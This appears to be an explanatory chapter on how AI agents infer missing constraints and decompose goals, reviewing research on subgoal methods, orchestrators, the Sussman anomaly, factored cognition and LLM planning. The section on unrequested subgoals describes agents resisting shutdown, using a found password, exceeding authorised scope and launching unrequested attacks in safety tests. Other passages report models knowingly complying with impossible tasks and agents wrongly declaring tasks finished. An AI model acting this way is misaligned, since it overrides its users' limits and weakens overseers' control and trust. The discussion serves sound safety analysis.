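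Some conditions aren't written anywhere, and the agent has to ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They removed details from descriptions of software faults and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents fixed more faults with the answers, but they were poor at telling an incomplete description from a complete one.

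An agent that asked about everything would be no use either. Some people suggested that models should have asked why the user was going to the car wash, but IBM's Chris Hay replied in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that this "would get annoying really quickly". A question is worth asking when the chance that the answer changes the plan, multiplied by the cost of getting it wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. If an agent estimates a 30% chance that somebody uses the hall in the evening, and a cold rehearsal would cost the school £100 in refunds, not asking has an expected cost of £30, which is more than the £5 of the head teacher's time that a question would take. But the agent can only make this calculation if it has thought of evening users, and a model that overlooks a constraint will usually also fail to ask about it.

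OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is better than its earlier models at working out what a request requires. According to the company, Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes mistook a correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and Astra's drop from 0.73 to 0.39 in *FDE-Gym* suggests that it still misses many constraints.

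### Subgoals nobody asked for

A specification can also fail by leaving out what the system must not do. The operators in GPS were a complete list of permitted moves, so the program could never adopt a subgoal outside it. An agent with a web browser and a command line has no such list and looks for whatever would help, including actions its user would never have approved.

Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that certain subgoals would help with almost any goal. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while switched off, so without special precautions a sufficiently capable one would resist being switched off. It would also have reason to acquire more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He used the term *instrumental convergence* for the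 pattern in which agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. Neither argument requires the machine to be hostile or to value survival for its own sake. Staying switched on becomes a subgoal because it helps the machine reach its goal, as telephoning the repair shop did in the nursery-school example.

A common objection is that this assumes a single-minded optimiser, which always takes the plan most likely to reach its one goal, however small the advantage. Suppose the school's agent could ask for access to the supplier's account, with a 90% chance of meeting the target, or use a password it has come across, with a 92% chance. A single-minded optimiser uses the password. A system that treats exceeding its permission as worse than a two-point drop in its chance of success asks for access, and one that accepts the first plan with at least an 80% chance may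 never consider the password. People pursue most of their goals in these less extreme ways, and nobody writes a single overriding goal into a language model.

The objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. An imperfect optimiser can still develop unwanted subgoals if it sometimes gives finishing the task more weight than the limit. Reinforcement learning could push a model that way if it rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them. Researchers would need to measure whether this happens, and how often.

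Some recent evidence suggests that agents exceed their limits. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured such behaviour in simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the rates don't describe the product people use. They also depend on both a model's tendency to attack and its skill, because a weaker model may have tried and failed. The figures support Omohundro and Bostrom only indirectly,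 because an agent can exceed its scope without seeking power or survival.

### Missing a constraint or disregarding it

When a system breaks a constraint, it may have failed to infer that the constraint applied, or it may have recognised the constraint and gone ahead anyway. One way to tell which happened is to state the constraint explicitly and see whether the behaviour changes.

Stating the missing prerequisite often helps models answer everyday questions. When Li and colleagues did this, correct answers rose by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, one of the models that missed constraints most often, after allowing for the effect of adding any clause at all. Most of the other models gained 7 points or less because they had less room to improve. This pattern is consistent with a failure of inference. The models seem to have already had the relevant knowledge, so *LLMs Know the Constraint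 But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes the fault as one of routing, in which a fact the model has stored doesn't affect its decision.

Wu and colleagues found the other failure too. Their tasks included carrying water in a slotted spoon and filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with numbers added that made them look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected tasks that made a model fail, so this is weak evidence about everyday use. Each model recognised the impossibility but complied anyway in between 13% and 44% of all its answers. The paper's most striking figure is that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after noticing the problem, but this leaves out the cases in which it noticed and refused. Including them lowers the figure to roughly 60%, which is still high.

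Complying with an impossible request is a different fault from exceeding one's authority, and it may come from eagerness to please the user. But in both cases a system can recognise the problem and still go ahead. The evidence on scope doesn't yet show whether agents recognise their limits and exceed them anyway, or misjudge where those limits are. Poor inference looks like the larger problem in the car-wash studies and probably in *FDE-Gym*, but better inference won't help an agent that breaks clear written limits.

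The remedies differ accordingly. If the school's agent writes out its specification before it starts, the head teacher can add the choir and correct "units" to "pounds". This review would not stop an agent that would sign a contract it knows it has no authority to sign, so the school also needs to withhold the power to sign.

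## How models split a goal into subgoals

Once the school's agent has a specification, it needs subgoals it can act on. A language model has no table like the one in GPS, so the subgoals have to come from an instruction in the prompt, habits learned in training, a program through which the model calls copies of itself, or an orchestrator that assigns the work. Many agents mix these methods.

### Splitting on instruction

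The oldest method needs only a prompt, which contains the request and an instruction or worked example showing how to break it up. The model responds with a written series of steps. In *chain-of-thought* prompting (2022), the model writes out its intermediate steps before the answer. In *least-to-most* prompting (2022), it lists simpler subproblems first and then solves them in order, using each answer in the next. *ReAct* (2022) alternates reasoning with tool calls, so the model reads each result before choosing its next action. In *Plan-and-Solve* (2023), a plan-and-execute method, the model writes a complete plan and then follows it. *ADaPT* (2024) tries the task directly and splits it only after a failure.

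At the school, a plan-and-execute agent might have started by collecting quotes for new lighting, because it would have fixed its plan before opening the meter file. A ReAct agent could change its next step after reading the file. But it keeps all its earlier results in one growing text, where it can lose track of dependencies, such as the need to record the temperatures before changing the heating.

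*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were the hardest in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps with a total of 457 tools and uses a program to check the apps' final state. ReAct completed 51.3% of the tasks, ADaPT 46.7% and Plan-and-Solve 29.3%. Plan-and-Solve's low score is consistent with the idea that committing to a plan early hurts performance. But a separate step chose beforehand which tools all three agents could use, and it sometimes left out a tool they needed.

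### Habits that reinforcement learning can strengthen

Reasoning models often break up a problem without being told to, and reinforcement learning is part of the reason. If the attempts that earned a reward tended to include subgoals, the model will set subgoals more often, even though nobody has marked which sentences were subgoals. This only works if the model already sets subgoals in some of its attempts.

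*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses Countdown to study how models set subgoals. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, a solver might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, set the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers, and find that 30 − 25 + 3 = 8.

The researchers gave the same training to two small models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues then looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

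- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting;
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target back to the starting numbers.

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the training began.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) on worked puzzles that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained placeholder text of the same length instead, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so the extra length didn't cause the improvement. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

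The evidence on subgoals is less favourable. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, which in Countdown can be trial and error, so it doesn't automatically make a model better at decomposition. Four numbers allow 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), many of them equivalent, and each is quick to check. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one solution after another.

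An agent can't try thousands of heating schedules on a real school, so setting subgoals might contribute more to the reward in a task like that. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the useful habits to vary with the task, but they tested only Countdown.

### Training aimed at decomposition

In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B conversations that required several tool calls over several turns. Its reasoning contained little decomposition and a great deal of second-guessing, which they call *lazy reasoning*. Accuracy rose when they supplied a suitable set of subgoals by hand.

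They then trained the model to produce such splits itself:

1. The model receives a request together with a reference solution, which is a correct series of tool calls, and writes subtasks that lead to it.
2. The same model works on each subtask separately.
3. A program joins the subtasks, the reasoning and the tool calls into one text, and discards the text if its calls don't match the reference.
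4. The researchers fine-tune the model on 40,000 of these texts. The model now sees only the request and its context, so it has to learn to produce the split without the solution.

Reinforcement learning follows, and here Xu and colleagues ran into a difficulty. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and gives each a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

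If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the model shifts towards the successful pair. But after fine-tuning, the attempts were so alike that they often earned the same reward, which made their advantages zero, and the model learned nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for words the model had been uncertain about, to keep it exploring.

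Accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, a test of tool use, rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, it rose from 29.0% to 47.6%. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage lowered the multi-turn score to 26.8%. The model rarely split these tasks before training, so there was little to reinforce, which fits the Countdown result. The bonus contributed much less than the fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning averaged 55.6% over the two benchmarks without the bonus and 57.6% with it.

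The reference solutions in step 1 were very important. Without reference solutions or worked examples, 73.8% of the model's decomposition attempts succeeded and its τ-bench score was 20.3%, lower than before any training. With both, 93.2% succeeded and the score was 37.1%. So Qwen3-8B learned to split tasks by itself, but it learned from splits it had made while looking at the reference solutions.

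Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used subgoals differently. Their method, MiRA, trains an agent to operate websites. A site gives no reward until the whole task is finished, so an agent that makes nine correct clicks and one wrong one learns nothing about the nine. In MiRA, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a list of subgoals for each task and checks which of them an agent has reached. A second network learns from these checks to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and each action earns

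reward = reward from the task + weight × (progress after − progress before)

Suppose a successful run of nine steps has three subgoals and reaches the first at step 2 and the second at step 4. Its progress is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4, and it rises to 1 by the end, so every useful step earns some credit. An agent that clicks back and forth between two pages should gain little, because going back cancels the credit it earned by moving forward.

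With MiRA, Google's Gemma3-12B went from completing 6.4% of tasks to 43.0%. Much of that gain did not come from subgoals, since ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations alone brought the model to 30.9%. The fairest comparison is with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that reached 35.1% with the same model, or about 13 fewer of the 165 tasks. MiRA's score also fell to about 35% when Wang and colleagues removed its progress estimate.

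After the training, agents got stuck mid-task in about 21% of runs, down from 33%. But they more often stopped at the wrong place and treated the task as finished, in about 31% of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewards successful endings so highly that the agent tries to finish even when it isn't sure.

MiRA teaches Gemma to follow a list of subgoals, but not to write one. The lists were useful but imperfect. Of the runs that completed every listed subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task. Only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal. The rest found another route, and an agent required to complete every subgoal would have missed those successes.

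Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a separate planner whose plans another model carries out. The planner's reward depends on how much its plan improves the other model's performance. This is a sensible way to judge how a goal is split, because a plan can look orderly and still not help the model that follows it.

### Recursive splitting

A model can also split a task with code. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed a method for inputs that are too long for a model to read at once. The model never receives the whole input. It works as follows:

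1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model how long it is, how it begins and how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code that inspects the input, cuts it up or searches it. The code can also call a language model on any piece.
3. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The model sees only a short extract of what the code prints.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model stores a final answer, which the program returns.

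If the school had 1,000 booking notes, the model could write three lines of code that loop through them, making one call per note to check whether the event needs a heated room. An agent that had to write out every request in words would run out of space or stop long before it reached the last note.

The *recursion depth* limits how many levels of model calls can be nested. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called model can itself write code that calls models. Zhang and colleagues ran tests on two long-text tasks. One requires labelling nearly every entry in a dataset and combining the labels, and the other requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries. The scores are out of 100.

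| Set-up | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with depth, most of all on the pairs task. Qwen3-Coder did worse beyond depth 1, because it often wrote code with syntax errors and each extra level gave it more chances to do so. Deeper splitting therefore helps only when a model is reliable enough at each level. The pairs task has only 20 questions, so small differences in those columns mean little.

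Splitting also matters less when the answer is in a few places. On a test of finding facts among 1,000 documents, the recursive method scored 88.0 at depth 0 and 92.0 at best with GPT-5. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0. Most of the benefit on this test came from keeping the text outside the prompt.

Models can learn this method with fairly little training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a larger model using it, and the small model's scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. A remaining problem is that a model struggling to find an answer may make a great many calls.

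### Subtasks that match the available tools

An agent can split a goal logically and still end up with a subgoal it can't carry out. For example, it can't get quotes from three electricity suppliers if it has no way to contact them. TaReD, a method Mao and colleagues propose, lets the agent look for tools while it is still splitting the task.

Before starting any task, an AI agent sorts the 457 tools of AppWorld into a tree with 137 categories, from broad areas such as shopping down to single operations. When it gets a task, the agent starts at the top of the tree and opens only the branches that look relevant. If the task is simple enough to do directly, the agent fetches the exact specifications of the tools it needs and calls them. Otherwise it splits the task into subtasks, notes which of them need results from others, and handles each in the same way. If a subtask fails, the agent goes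 back to the task above it and can revise the split.

In one example, a user asks an agent to read a project deadline in an email and add it to a to-do list. The agent finds the email branch and the to-do branch, and makes one subtask for each. It reads the message, stores the deadline and passes only that to the to-do subtask. It looks up how to create a to-do item only when it is about to create one.

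TaReD completed 69.3% of the tasks on which ReAct had managed 51.3%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 40 percentage points" is over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest of the rivals. When Mao and colleagues kept TaReD's recursive splitting but replaced the tree with the fixed selection of tools that the other agents had used, the score fell to 51.3%, the same as ReAct's. Recursion alone therefore added nothing to this score, though it did make the agent more consistent across variants of the same task. When the agent could add missing tools to the fixed selection during the task, the score was 58.7%. Putting short descriptions of all 457 tools in the prompt gave only 52.0%, so making the tools visible wasn't enough.

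These results come from one model and one set of apps, and searching the tree takes extra calls and time. But they suggest that a planner needs information about what it can do before it finalizes how to divide the work. GPS had this information from the start, in its tables.

### An orchestrator and its workers

In many products the orchestrator is an ordinary model instructed to delegate work to other instances, its workers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, went further and trained its model Kimi K2.5 for the role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator.

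Moonshot calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. Creating a sub-agent is one of the orchestrator's possible actions, so training can make it more or less likely in a given situation. Rewarding only correct answers would teach the orchestrator little about when to delegate, because it could earn the reward while doing all the work itself or while creating sub-agents that contribute nothing. Moonshot therefore also uses a measure called *Critical-Steps*, which penalises splits that only look parallel.

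Such a measure counts the steps in the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose the supply contract takes 10 steps to read, the bookings calendar 10 and the meter file 40. One agent needs 60 steps to read all three. Three workers in parallel need 40, because the slowest takes that long. Giving half the meter file to a fourth worker would reduce this to 20. If the fourth worker reread the contract instead, there would still be four workers, but the work would take 40 steps.

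According to *Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000. A larger team doesn't necessarily perform better. Moonshot hasn't released enough detail about the training for others to reproduce it, so it's hard to tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside comparison of models as orchestrators, measures the average number of workers running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it took. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Orchestrators typically fail in this way, by starting workers that wait for one another or repeat the same work. On this evidence, K2.5 doesn't divide work any better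 than Sonnet 4.6.

The orchestrator can also be much smaller than its workers. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to assign up to four subtasks at a time to models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning came first and used 4,470 runs that had ended in a correct answer, with preference given to those that had recovered from a tool failure. Reinforcement learning then used only questions that a larger model answered correctly in some of eight attempts and wrongly in others. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong teach it almost nothing because every attempt earns the same reward, the problem that stalled training in *D-CORE*.

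### Who decides on the split

Some agents leave very little of this to the model. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, present a harness for small models that decides whether to split a request before any model starts work on it. It gives the request a score from 0 to 10:

score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning depth

The harness gives each item a score of up to 10 by counting words, conjunctions and keywords. It sends requests with a total above a threshold to several agents. This rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it measures how the request is worded. "Cut the school's electricity bill by a fifth without making any classroom colder" has 13 words, which gives a length score of 2. If the request matched none of the keywords for domains or tools and counted as simple reasoning, with a score of 3, its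 total would be 0.15 × 2 + 0.20 × 3, or 0.9. The harness would then classify the request as trivial, even though the work would take months.

The other systems leave more to the model, but each also relies on something that people or a stronger model supplied.

| System | Supplied from outside | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Subgoals for training, from Gemini 2.5 Pro | The actions |
| D-CORE | Reference solutions during training | The subtasks |
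| TaReD | The tree of tools and the procedure for using it | The subtasks, and whether to split them again |
| Recursive language models | Instructions for calling a model from code, and a maximum depth | Where to cut the input and how many calls to make |
| Kimi K2.5 | A reward that penalises useless workers | When to create a worker |

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such help can matter by giving GPT-5.2 long problems made up of interdependent parts, in five subjects. The model solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with the recursive method, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to decompose the problems.

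The average combines very different results across subjects. In chess, the recursive method without hints raised the score from 36.6% to 93.0%. In mathematics it lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. With the hints, the score rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science. GPT-5.2 had the same tools with and without the hints, so it could carry out a good split of these problems but often failed to find one.

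A similar comparison for the school would give one agent only the head teacher's request, and give another the request plus the table of subgoals and what each one depends on. If the second agent saved much more money, the ability to split the goal would have come largely from whoever wrote the table.

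## Goals whose parts depend on one another

A complete list of subgoals can still fail, because reaching one subgoal can undo another. The usual example is the *Sussman anomaly*, a puzzle with three toy blocks. It is named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s in his work at MIT on programs that learn to plan.

### The Sussman anomaly

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. The solver has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. The goal splits into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and the tower is finished when both are true.

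A solver that begins with "A on B" proceeds like this:

1. It moves C to the table, because C is in the way.
2. It moves A onto B, which completes the first subgoal.
3. It now has to pick up B, but A is on top. It moves A back to the table and so undoes the first subgoal.
4. It moves B onto C.
5. It moves A onto B again.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The solver puts B on C in one move, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. It then has to take B and C off again to free A before it can put A on B. These four moves only bring it to the position after step 2 above, and it needs seven moves in all.

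The best plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C", so the solver has to leave "A on B" unfinished while it achieves "B on C". A program that takes the shortest route to one subgoal before it considers the next will miss this plan, even though its list of subgoals is correct.

### Independent, serialisable and interacting subgoals

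Richard Korf (1987), in *Planning as Search*, classified subgoals by how work on one affects the others.

- Subgoals are *independent* if each action changes the distance to only one of them. People can work on them in any order, or at the same time, and join the results. Reading the school's supply contract and reading its bookings calendar are independent.
- Subgoals are *serialisable* if there is an order in which a solver can reach them one after another without undoing an earlier one. The school can change its heating and then choose a tariff to suit.
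- Subgoals *interact* in the strong sense, which Korf calls non-serialisable, if every order forces the solver to undo an earlier one, at least for a while. Someone who has finished two layers of a Rubik's Cube has to disturb them to finish the third, because the only turns that leave them intact spin the third layer as a whole.

Korf's definition requires only that a suitable order exist, and one does for the blocks. If the solver moves C to the table before it puts B on C, it can add A at the end without undoing anything. But the subgoal "B on C" doesn't itself require moving C. Adding a third subgoal, "C on the table", and achieving it first makes the right order easy to follow. So a planner can sometimes deal with interference by choosing better subgoals, without searching more.

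At the school, saving electricity at night similarly conflicts with lowering the morning peak. An agent that completed "use fewer units" and then turned to "lower the peak" might switch the night heating back on. The staggered start resolves the conflict, and the agent can find it only by considering both subgoals together.

### Factored cognition

Some researchers hope that people and models can avoid most of this trouble. The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that many small contributions can add up to hard intellectual work, even if each contributor knows little about the rest. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea, and the non-profit lab Ought built a research programme on it. In Christiano's version, a person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of himself. Each copy can do the same, and returns its answer to whoever asked.

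One argument for the hypothesis is that ordinary organisations already divide work this way. Thousands of engineers design an airliner that none of them fully understands. Small contributions are also easier to check, which was Christiano's main reason for interest. People who can judge each small step might be able to supervise a system whose whole output they could not judge. A language model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so large jobs must be divided in some way regardless.

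Ought tested the idea with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group caught some false arguments because a step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

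*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a model trained to solve five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, by splitting hard questions into easier ones. The model learned from answers it had assembled from its own replies to the easier questions, and never saw correct answers to the hard ones. It needed only modestly more training to solve the tasks than a model that had the correct answers. However, a hand-written program showed it how to split each question, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could find the splits itself.

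An OpenAI team led by Jeff Wu ran a harder test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries until one remained. For about 5% of books, the final summary matched the quality of those written by people. Many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

The book experiment illustrates the main objection, that short messages can't convey some kinds of understanding. Suppose a gardener limps in chapter 2 of a detective story and the limp identifies the murderer in chapter 30. Someone summarising only chapter 2 has no reason to mention it. Defenders reply that the contributor at the top can send a follow-up question, such as "Does anyone limp?", and that contributors can share notes of any length. This works once somebody knows what to ask, but less well when the understanding is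 a sense of which approaches are promising. A mathematician may build up that sense over months and be unable to write it down, and a newcomer who needs a month to acquire it can't make a useful ten-minute contribution.

The amount of work is another problem. If every question leads to ten more and the tree splits at five levels, there are 100,000 questions at the bottom.

None of these experiments tested a task that normally takes people months of immersion. The recursive method described in the last section is factored cognition written as code. It produced a large gain in chess and a large loss in mathematics, which suggests that success depends on the task and on how well it is split.

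### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much the task matters. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose results a final step simply joins together;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns and checks the work;
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another;
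- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

A 2026 revision covers six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine models before the last two benchmarks were run, which leaves 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The table compares average success rates for a single agent and a centralised team.

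| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Company analysis | 35% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software faults | 52% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

The gain on Finance Agent was 80.8% relative to the single agent. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the average change was close to zero.

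A likely reason appears in the records of individual runs. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup takes a single step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. In the finance task, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the business, without waiting for one another.

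Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a fixed limit on reasoning, which was the same in total for teams and single agents and averaged about 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralised team 27.7, so the team used much of its allowance on coordination. A team also has to compress its history into messages, which loses detail that a single agent keeps. That detail is essential when each step depends on the exact result of the previous one.

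This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, though they also mean that every message leaves less room for reasoning, and a team with a larger budget might lose less. Starting scores differed too. The single agent scored 35% on the finance task and 57% on the crafting task, so the finance team had more room to improve. Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent passes about 45%. The evidence for that threshold is weaker than they suggest, because the term for it in their statistical model lost significance when they allowed for similarities between runs on the same benchmark. A low starting score also doesn't guarantee a gain, as Terminal-Bench shows.

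Adding agents eventually hurts performance, even on tasks where a team helps. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents doing web research performed best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern in the tokens agents use to build applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing.

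### The dispute over whether language models can plan

A poor result from an agent may reflect a bad plan or bad execution of a good one. To tell which, researchers can ask the agent for its whole plan before it acts and check the plan with a program.

Early results were poor, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, concluded from them that language models can't plan. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that a model recalls and adapts plans from its training. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is, whereas a planning program searches longer when a problem requires it. Kambhampati's group also found that models were unreliable at judging their own plans.

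Their most persuasive evidence came from puzzles disguised with new names. A planning program uses only the rules, so renaming the blocks and moves doesn't affect its results. GPT-4 solved about a third of small block-stacking problems, but very few of the same problems under other names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives an example in which "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and an empty hand became "harmony". A model the researchers had trained to plan scored 0%, and tended to ignore the new rules and write out moves from the ordinary puzzle. The models in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) also struggled to produce plans, even with a full formal description of the problem.

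Kambhampati's proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, gives the model a smaller role. The model generates a plan and external verifiers check it. If they find faults, the model receives a list of them and tries again. The verifiers provide the guarantee that an accepted plan works.

Reasoning models have since improved on these results. Kambhampati's own group reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the small block puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, though it did much worse on longer problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a far harder test of 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, a standard planning language descended from STRIPS, and had one attempt without tools. A program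 called VAL checked every plan.

The three conventional planners used for comparison each had 30 minutes per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won tracks of the 2023 competition. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced every meaningful name.

| System | Plain names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
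| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Names still help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks without them. Its written reasoning shows that it still recognised the familiar puzzles in four domains, including block-stacking, but never in the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so recognition doesn't explain its score.

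In block-stacking problems, the model often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This order makes the subgoals serialisable, so a later step never undoes an earlier one, as can happen in the Sussman anomaly. It gives the best plan for Sussman's three blocks, but with more blocks it can waste moves on some that are already in the right place. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the extra moves did not count against the model. Conventional planners still have a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

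Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, while LAMA solved 15. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and LAMA solved 34. The planners ran on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce long, valid plans for unfamiliar problems. Kambhampati and his colleagues have attributed such progress to training in which verifiers rewarded correct answers, so that the model gradually absorbed the verifiers' judgements. They may well be right about where the ability came from, but the plans are still valid.

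The practical half of his position has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and someone using its plans without VAL wouldn't know which to trust. Each task also came as a complete formal description. Nobody has written such a description for the school, and no equivalent of VAL could check a plan that depends on how the supplier and the teachers respond.

### Limits on the whole plan

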